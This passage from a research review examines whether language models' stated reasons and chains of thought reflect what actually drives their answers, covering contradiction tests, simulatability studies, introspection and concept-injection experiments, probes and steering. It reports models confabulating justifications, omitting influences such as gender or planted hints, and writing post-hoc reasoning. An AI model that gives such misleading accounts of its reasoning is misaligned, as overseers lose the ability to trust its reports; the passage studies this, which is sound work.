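### Could the contradictions be honest mistakes?

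Chance alone is a weak explanation of the results, although a sceptic could reply that a model with poor knowledge will contradict itself by accident. If a model answered every question by tossing a fair coin, at least 15 of its 20 responses would agree in about 4 per cent of pairs. But the second condition would exclude nearly all of these pairs, because the model's answers across a whole type of question would almost never lean by 5 points.

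Biased guessing is harder to rule out. A model that answered at random, with a 60 per cent chance of "yes", would reach 15 "yes" responses in about 13 per cent of pairs, close to GPT-4o-mini's rate. With 100 responses to each question, such a model would almost never give the same answer three quarters of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues collected that many responses only for the eight models with the lowest rates, which did not include GPT-4o-mini, and an average of 76 per cent of those models' unfaithful pairs still met the conditions. If a model guesses with a bias and then cites specific dates or distances it hasn't learned, its justification is still invented.

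One example about two Indian films is particularly difficult to put down to ignorance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, knew that *Taal* came out in 1999 but didn't know the date of *Puratchikkaaran*. It said that *Taal* was the later film in 25 of 25 attempts, and that *Puratchikkaaran* was the later film in 23 of 25. If D is the date that the model comes up with for *Puratchikkaaran*, and the question doesn't influence D, then

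P(D before 1999) + P(D after 1999) ≤ 1

The observed shares add up to 1.00 + 0.92 = 1.92. Random errors about the date can't produce a total above 1, because each date supports at most one of the two answers. The date the model gave must have depended on how the question was worded. The model admitted uncertainty about the dates in 32 per cent of its thinking, but never in its final replies.

The calculation doesn't show whether the answer or the date came first. The model may have leaned towards "yes" and picked a date to fit. Or the wording may have led it to recall a particular date, which then determined the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out the second possibility. In that case, the false date would be the real basis for the answer, and the explanation would omit only the effect of the wording. Different recall is a weaker explanation for cases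 where the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, although the wording could have prompted that change too.

Letting a model abstain does not remove the problem either. When the researchers let five models answer "N/A" if neither answer was clearly right, the rate fell from 7.42 to 4.76 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 13.49 to 12.81 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. It rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking.

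Balasubramanian and colleagues also point out that contradictory answers can each have a faithful explanation. For example, the word "salad" earlier in a conversation might lead a model to use the culinary sense of "fruit" and say that an olive is not a fruit because it is savoury. Savouriness could be the model's real reason, even though the explanation doesn't mention the earlier word "salad".

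## The case that stated reasons carry information about the decision

An explanation can be useful even if it leaves out part of what caused the answer. In the "salad" example, the stated reason for excluding the olive was that it is savoury. A reader can use that reason to guess how the model would classify a sweeter food, provided that savouriness influenced the answer.

Several recent studies test guesses of this kind. The experiments with planted cues and reversed questions were designed to catch bad explanations instead. They show that models sometimes invent their reasons, but they reveal little about how informative a typical explanation is.

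### Predicting a model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should become better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. Their test has five steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual question, which is a slightly changed version of the first one.
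3. A second model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first answer, and guesses how the first model will answer the counterfactual question.
4. The predictor also makes a guess with the explanation in view.
5. The first model answers the counterfactual question, and the researchers check both guesses.

The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

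gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 78 per cent with them, the gain is (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.27, which means the explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 27 per cent. A gain of 1 would mean that the predictor made no mistakes with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that they made its predictions worse. A rise from 90 to 98 per cent is also eight points, but the gain is 0.80 because there were fewer errors to remove.

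The result depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual questions. If a question differs too much from the original, predicting the answer takes knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer must also know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Questions that a program creates by editing the original can instead be incoherent, such as one about a patient whose medical details contradict each other.

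To avoid both problems, the researchers used real records from seven existing data sets and paired records that differed in at most two features. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One data set consisted of moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. Each data set supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

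All of these are choices between two answers about people and cases, not everyday objects. A version for category questions could describe an unnamed food that grows on a tree, has a stone, tastes savoury and is usually eaten cured. Suppose a model answers that this food is not a fruit because it is savoury. That explanation suggests the answer will change to "yes" if the next description makes the taste sweet, but stay "no" if it instead changes the tree to a vine. Without the explanation, a predictor would have to guess whether the answer depended on the taste, the stone or the plant.

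Naming the foods would bring back the problem with the dollar bill, because whether "savoury" rules out an avocado depends on how savoury the model takes an avocado to be.

### How much the explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from every model improved the predictions. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, corresponding to accuracy rises of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the errors.

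The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and task the explanations had no detectable benefit or made predictions worse. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. Preliminary tests also suggested that explanations become more informative during post-training, and that they help more when the model states higher confidence. Both results count against the idea that post-training only teaches models to write confident prose.

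Inconsistent answers limit how well any explanation can help predict what a model will say. If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering "yes" to a question about an olive, even an observer who knows everything about the model will predict its next answer correctly only 70 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking them each counterfactual question many times. An ideal predictor, which always named the model's most likely answer, would have reached a gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so most of the shortfall came from something other than randomness in the models' answers.

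The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 per cent for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

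That explanation left out the effect of gender, as did the explanations in the earlier test about blond hair. But concealed bias doesn't seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the person's education or occupation changed between the two questions, but no more common if their race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task. If this holds for category questions, a model might misstate how much taste affects its decision about whether something is a fruit.

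### People as predictors

All of these predictors were language models, so the results don't show that people can use the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models. They used short yes/no factual questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explanations from three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B). Some of the follow-up questions came from language models and others from controlled edits, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"

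With explanations, a weaker model judge's accuracy rose by about 0.31 on average, and a stronger judge's by about 0.15. The judges could decide that the first answer gave no basis for a prediction, which probably explains why the weaker judge scored only 0.405 without explanations on one set of yes/no questions. Part of its improvement may therefore have come from guessing more often.

The 28 human participants improved much less. They predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. With 700 questions in each condition, the difference is about 14 correct predictions, which could well be due to chance. On Mayne and colleagues' scale, the gain would be about 5 per cent (0.020 / 0.386).

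The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their notes suggest why it rose more than their accuracy. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that applied directly to the next question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations contained persuasive details that had no bearing on the next answer. In Hong and Roth's example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

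Both studies found that explanations help language models predict other models' answers. Hong and Roth also count their human result as an improvement, but it is too small to establish that people benefit. A model judge can't simply replace a person either, because the judge and the participants made the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time. The human study was small, and its participants were predicting a model that is now several generations old. Even so, the result suggests that when someone asks a model about olives, its reason may make them feel that they understand how it classifies food without making them much better at predicting what it will say about an avocado.

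### Comparing a model's explanations with an outsider's

An explanation can help readers predict a model's other answers without being faithful. The imagined model called an olive a fruit because the two words often occur together, but gave the olive's seed as its reason. A reader who believes that reason will predict that the model also calls a tomato a fruit. The prediction may well be right, because many texts also pair "tomato" with "fruit", even though seeds influenced neither answer.

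A botanist who had never used the model could have written the same explanation, and it would have been just as helpful. But if a model's own explanations lead to better predictions than an outsider's, they probably contain information specific to that model.

A model may be able to explain its answers better than an outside observer could if it has privileged access, meaning information about its own processing that someone observing its behaviour lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person knows directly but everyone else has to infer from what that person says and does. If models have privileged access to their reasons, asking for those reasons could reveal something that no amount of watching their answers would. Otherwise, a user could get an equally good explanation from another model, or could change the question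 and see how the answer changes.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain from each source of explanations, averaged over the top three models in each family. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model family | Own explanations (%) | Another model's explanations (%) | Difference (points) |
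|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Every model family did better with its own explanations than with substitutes, by a small but statistically significant margin. The substitutes produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what made the explanations useful was not specific to the model that wrote them.

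Even the small remaining advantage has more than one possible source. Most of these models write a chain of thought before answering, and a model may have drawn on that text when explaining itself. Gemma 3 does not, and it still had an advantage, though the smallest of the five. The outsiders were also poorly informed, because they had not studied how the model answered other questions. An outsider that had seen hundreds of the model's judgements about food might explain its answer about the olive better than the model could.

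### Models that predict their own behaviour

In a 2024 experiment, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model could. This suggested that the first model had information that was not available from its behaviour alone.

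The result has a simple explanation that doesn't require the model to have insight into its reasons. Asked how it would answer "Is an olive a fruit?", a model could start to work out its answer and report that. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues recognised this possibility themselves. Such a model would have privileged access to its answer, since no outsider can run the same network, but it could predict its "yes" perfectly without having any information about why it would give that answer.

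Song and colleagues did not find the same advantage in judgements about language. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, give a slightly different account, in which there was some advantage for a model's own replies but similarity between models largely explained it. Models with similar designs and training tend to make similar judgements, so one can describe another fairly well without access to its workings.

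Song and colleagues also challenged a claim that a model can tell what temperature it is running at. Aoki and colleagues recount that the model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. Another model could guess the temperature just as well by reading the same text. The first model had inferred its answer from evidence that anyone could see, although its report seemed to describe a hidden setting.

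A stated reason about an olive could arise in the same way. After answering "no", a model can write that olives are savoury, based on its own answer and on why people usually exclude them. This would be the kind of inference that Nisbett and Wilson attribute to people, and it would sometimes be correct.

### Training models to explain themselves

Some of the failures in these studies may reflect a lack of training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models on experimentally established facts about how a model works. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what.

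Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right only 8.9 per cent of the time, largely because it almost always predicted its answer would stay the same. This matches the earlier finding that models seldom report following a planted cue. After training, it got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached 58.1 per cent. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting what would happen if the researchers replaced part of Qwen's internal activity (64.0 per cent against 54.1).

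A third task makes the source of the advantage clearer. The models received pieces of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity and had to describe what kind of text each piece responds to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.0. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another better when their internal activity is more similar. This would account for the self-explainer's advantage and explain why a closely related model can share it.

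A model trained on fixed facts may also learn to recite descriptions of how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested for this using the slight changes that training makes to a model's behaviour. Suppose a model originally changes its answer from B to A when it sees a hint, and the researchers train it to say so. If the training also happens to make it answer B with or without the hint, the description is no longer true.

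When the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for the hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request. The model had therefore learned to do more than repeat its training examples. The effect appeared only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. When the researchers then replaced parts of the model's internal activity, the changes that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation (a correlation of 0.89). They do not claim that the model is aware of its own processing.

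These tasks use a narrow set of planted influences. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in responses to a wide range of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a function in a computer program could return. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but were not used as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

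Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict this about the other. Training improved the predictions, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

The conflict with Li and colleagues' results may come from differences between the tasks. To say what it would answer without a hint, a model can answer the question again, and a copy of Qwen is good at giving Qwen's answers. Answering again would not show why a model misread a computer program. If so, a model may have an advantage in predicting that it will call an olive a fruit, but not in explaining which of the olive's properties led to that answer.

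Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues report that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their specific, confident claims about what would change the model's behaviour were often wrong. The stronger judge also had less to gain in Hong and Roth's study. Explanations seem most useful to those who understand the model least, but these readers are also the least able to spot a bad explanation.

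### Planting a concept inside the model

The most direct test of privileged access is to change something inside a model that leaves no trace in its text. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in 2025 with a method called concept injection. According to Singh and colleagues, the prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so in only some trials. In those trials, Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity. Claude missed many of the injections but detected some, and it rarely reported one that had not happened.

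Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment tests privileged access, because no outsider could have learned about the injection from the conversation. But they dispute what Claude detected. Injecting a concept was the only thing in Lindsey's design that made the model's internal state unusual, so a model could give the right answers by reacting to anything unusual, without representing that someone had altered its internal activity.

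To separate the two possibilities, the researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its internal activity unchanged. They could not use the version of Claude that Lindsey had tested, so they used open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. The researchers then asked the models to choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "neither". Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered "neither".

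Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers did as well or better using only the representations of individual words in the input, without any of the later processing. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label. The models had therefore probably been classifying the text rather than reporting on their internal activity.

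Aoki and colleagues got a similar result when they tested whether models can control their internal states. They told four models to repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score, which the researchers secretly computed from the models' internal activity. The effects were small and inconsistent. But controlling an internal state is harder than reporting one, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations.

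None of this shows that models lack introspection. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the existing evidence is insufficient, and they say that researchers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The open models they tested may also differ from Claude. Even complete success would have been weak evidence that stated reasons carry information about the decision, because noticing a foreign concept is a different task from identifying why a model called an olive a fruit.

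### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues address the question by examining the network's internals. They distinguish between an accurate report, which matches how the model behaves, and a grounded one, which arises from the process it describes. For example, a model might correctly report that it based its answer about an olive on the olive being savoury, but have guessed that reason from common sense. Its report would be accurate but not grounded.

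Their experiment used arbitrary preferences, so the model could not work them out from common sense. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five attributes, which for the washing machines included noise and price. The model learned only from examples of the right choices and never saw the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

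| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before its reports of how it was choosing became accurate, and nobody had trained it to make those reports. The weights behind its choices were random and each report came from a new conversation, so the model could not have inferred the weights from general knowledge or from its earlier choices. Smaller models in the family also learned to choose well but never learned to report their preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report preferences opposite to those their choices showed.

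The researchers then compared 32 pairs of versions of the model in which both versions made good choices but only one gave accurate reports. For each version, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the versions that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. This is evidence that the accurate reports shared a cause with the choices.

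The two groups overlap, so the method can't tell whether a particular report is genuine. The method also applies to small additions to a model that were trained on artificial preferences with a simple mathematical form. Judging a borderline fruit is more like weighing five attributes than like diagnosing heart disease, and weighing attributes resembles Hampton's account of how people compare an item with a typical member of a category. But a model learns about olives from a lot of text that also contains people's reasons for classifying them. It could learn the answer and the reason separately, which the experiment made impossible.

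### What would change each side's mind

Those who think that explanations are informative rely mainly on behavioural evidence. Mayne and colleagues consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it improves predictions of the model's behaviour, so finding no improvement on well-chosen questions would count against them. They also claim that models have privileged access, which would be doubtful if outsiders who had studied a model's behaviour could explain it equally well. Karvonen and colleagues' result is some evidence that outsiders can, though they compared predictions rather than explanations and used two small models.

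The critics want more than a successful prediction. Song and colleagues, as Singh and colleagues summarise them, require a model's reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues add that the model must represent its own internal states as such. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity exceeds some threshold. The rule would detect many injections and would have privileged access to them, but nobody would say it was introspecting. To convince the critics, researchers would need experiments in which real self-monitoring and such a shortcut lead to different reports, along with evidence from inside the network of a separate monitoring process.

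A stated reason can be informative without meeting this standard. A user who wants to know why a model said "no" about the olive needs the reason to depend on whatever produced the answer, and a shortcut could provide that. The critics' arguments therefore count more against claims of self-awareness than against the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models and its use for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge privileged access possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

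A test on food could address both sides. Researchers would give an outside model a large record of a first model's answers to descriptions like the one of the olive, then have both models explain the same new answers from the first model. Predictors would use each set of explanations to guess the first model's answers to changed descriptions. The researchers would then alter the part of the first model's internal activity that represents taste. If its answer about the olive changed from "no" to "yes" and it stopped citing savouriness, the answer and the reason would share a cause. If the answer changed but the model still called the olive's savoury taste decisive, the reason would have a different cause from the answer.

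## Whether the answer is settled before the reasons are written

When a model says "no" about the olive and then explains that olives are savoury, the explanation can't have produced the answer because the model wrote it afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could have produced it, but the answer may already have been settled before the model started writing. In that case, researchers call the chain of thought post-hoc reasoning.

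Evidence of post-hoc reasoning would support the case that stated reasons are invented, because reasons that made no difference to the answer cannot have produced it. But it would not settle the dispute. If the olive's savoury taste determined the answer inside the network, a chain of thought about taste would describe the real cause, even though the model did not need to write it to reach that answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful but see no strong reason to expect it to be.

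### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues tested for post-hoc reasoning by truncating chains of thought to see whether the answer changed. Their model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, wrote 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. Most chains had three to six sentences. The researchers removed each chain, then restored it one sentence at a time, asking the model for its answer at every stage.

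The table covers five of the tests. The truncation score is roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the chain. The mistake score is the same measure for a second experiment, in which they inserted an error into the chain.

| Test | Truncation score | Mistake score | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) |
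|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |
| Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| Logic exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |

Reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on the science tests but more than 60 per cent on algebra. On the logic exam it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

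The model is long out of date. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning, so newer models may need it for fewer of these questions.

### Inserting a mistake

In the second experiment, another model rewrote one sentence of the chain to include an error, and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2 per cent of the population. When the error changed 24 to 20, the first model evidently relied on the altered text, because it calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67 per cent.

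Experiments of this kind can mislead when the chain of reasoning ends by stating the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) altered the last third of the reasoning for school arithmetic problems, and a small Qwen model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the sentence stating the answer, the same kind of alteration lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had apparently been copying the stated answer. Lanham and colleagues' experiment is less exposed to this problem because their model wrote its own conclusion after the mistake.

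Garcia also checked when models settled on an answer while writing their own reasoning about arithmetic. They settled early in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, so the written steps seem to help produce the answer in arithmetic.

Reasoning can also improve accuracy without working as an argument. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models finished chains of thought, either intact or scrambled. In one setting, accuracy was 49.9 per cent with no chain, 84.2 per cent with an intact chain, 83.5 per cent with the sentences in random order, and 69.6 per cent with all the words in random order. Encyclopedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the wording of the reasons mattered. In a chain of thought about whether an olive is a fruit, phrases such as "develops from a flower" might push a model towards "yes" whatever argument they belong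 to.

### Reading the answer in advance

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal state. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small assistants from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question:

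- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man using an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a conclusion follows from some given facts.

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the internal state at the final colon. To build it, the researchers took 500 training questions and averaged the states that came before a "yes" and those that came before a "no". The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of internal states:

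w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question with internal state x, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between x and w, so the score rises as x points more closely towards "yes". The researchers measured the probe's success by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

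They also replaced the reasoning with three dots or with a false version that GPT-5 wrote, and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows the results averaged over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) | Probe AUC | Answers changed without reasoning (%) | Answers changed by false reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 | 7 | 68 |
| Social judgements | −0.2 | 0.996 | 1 | 18 |
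| Sport | 9.4 | 0.910 | 24 | 36 |
| Logic | 9.7 | 0.748 | 6 | 32 |

The probe was almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and weakest on logic, where reasoning helped most. This is consistent with models settling easy questions at once and working out harder ones as they write.

The logic results also show a weakness in truncation. Removing the reasoning changed only 6 per cent of answers, although the probe could not read them accurately in advance. A model may work out its answer after the dots, when it has to reply, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model had settled on it before the reasoning began.

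False reasoning changed 68 per cent of the answers about anachronisms, even though the probe could read those answers almost perfectly. The false reasoning GPT-5 wrote implied the opposite answer without stating it, so the models weren't simply copying a conclusion. Evidently, reasoning can still change an early answer that a probe reads easily.

A successful probe may also have detected something less specific than a decision. When Cox and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, the results for anachronisms included "impossible". They suggest that the probes pick up general concepts such as implausibility, and that these concepts then determine the answer.

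In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) used a "lens" that shows the word a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. They asked Gemma 3 4B to reason step by step through a set of questions. For simple questions that required recalling a fact, the right answer was already the top word before any reasoning in 89 to 92 per cent of cases. For questions that took several steps, the figure was 39 to 63 per cent. In puzzles about order, the answer emerged only in the final reasoning steps. These figures cover only questions the model went on to answer correctly.

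The same study shows that a lens can read a word that the model does not use. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first works out "Texas". In questions of this kind, the researchers could read the state or country both at the city's name and just before the answer. Swapping it for another at the city's name could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time, but the model did not use the copy that appeared just before the answer.

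### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether their probes had found something that affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means altering a model's internal state as it writes. At every new token, they replaced the state x with

x + αw

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They started from questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

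Steering often reversed the answer, and did so more often than random pushes for every model and task. Strong random pushes reversed about half of the answers, the rate expected from guessing, so they seem to have damaged the models' reasoning in general. Random pushes affected the largest model in each family least, so the effect of steering was clearest there.

GPT-5-mini sorted the resulting chains of thought by whether their premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200, it classified 47 as confabulation, in which false premises support the wrong answer. For example, one model originally gave a true premise about the footballer Lionel Messi, but under steering it wrote that he "is a basketball player" and answered accordingly. Another 40 chains had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. In one, the model restated that limes were the cheapest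 fruit on a stall, then wrote that this was implausible.

More than half of the sample, 108 chains, failed on both counts, and these failures became more common as the steering became stronger. GPT-5-mini classified the remaining 5 chains as sound, though all the answers were wrong. On a second pass, it repeated 81.5 per cent of its labels.

The claim about Messi is invented in the sense that it is false, but it may still have helped produce the answer. Steering could have led the model to write the false premise, and the premise could then have led it to "yes". This can't explain the limes example, where the reasoning supported the opposite answer. But the researchers were still steering when the models wrote their final answers, so steering may have forced those answers directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether steering changed an early commitment to an answer.

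Steering is also an artificial influence. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) instead planted hints in prompts and trained probes to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted answer. They excluded chains of thought that mentioned the hint. Probes applied to the model's internal state before any reasoning predicted the switch about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain.

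The most effective hint presented an answer as the model's own and asked it to explain its reasoning. Hints also changed more answers to common-sense questions than to algebra problems. Category questions may be similarly vulnerable, because they also leave room to argue for either answer.

### Strong and weak beliefs

The strength of a model's initial preference seems to affect what it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated this strength from the probabilities a model gives the options when it answers directly. They used the same entropy measure used to score repeated answers, scaled from 0 (certainty) to 1 (no preference among the options). On a yes/no question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 scores 0.08, and one that gives it 0.7 scores 0.88.

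In their main analysis, Wan and colleagues studied Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model strongly favoured one answer at the start, its reasoning was shorter, concentrated on that answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The model also tended to keep its original answer, whether right or wrong. They compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe.

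They then gave OLMo 2 7B and Mistral reasoning from each other that supported an answer the receiving model had not chosen. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo accepted Mistral's conclusion 50 per cent of the time when its own belief was strong and 78 per cent when it was weak. Mistral accepted OLMo's conclusion 51 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively.

"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of this. A model that is confident because it knows the answer should resist a bad argument, and easy questions need less explanation. The clearest evidence of a problem is that confident wrong answers also tended to stay the same after the reasoning.

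### Differences between kinds of model

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of model on common-sense, analytical and difficult science questions. Ordinary assistants changed their initial answer after reasoning in 25 per cent of cases. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning changed theirs in 24 per cent, but more of their changes were corrections. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, changed theirs in 65 per cent and were much less confident in their initial answers.

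The probability of an answer could change during the reasoning even if the answer itself did not, so the researchers measured the probability of the final answer after each step. For ordinary assistants it stayed mostly flat, except on difficult questions. For distilled models it often rose sharply near the end. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, it shifted clearly even when the final answer matched the first.

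Cox and colleagues got different results for a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, than for their five assistants. Probes predicted its answers less well on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a model does more of its deciding as it writes, although their method of steering may not suit it.

A model may also settle on its answer partway through its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically make temporary guesses, then switch abruptly to a stable answer, often well before the reasoning ends. The later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with negligible effect on performance. A single chain of thought can therefore include both steps that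 helped produce the answer and steps written after it was settled.

### What this implies for category questions

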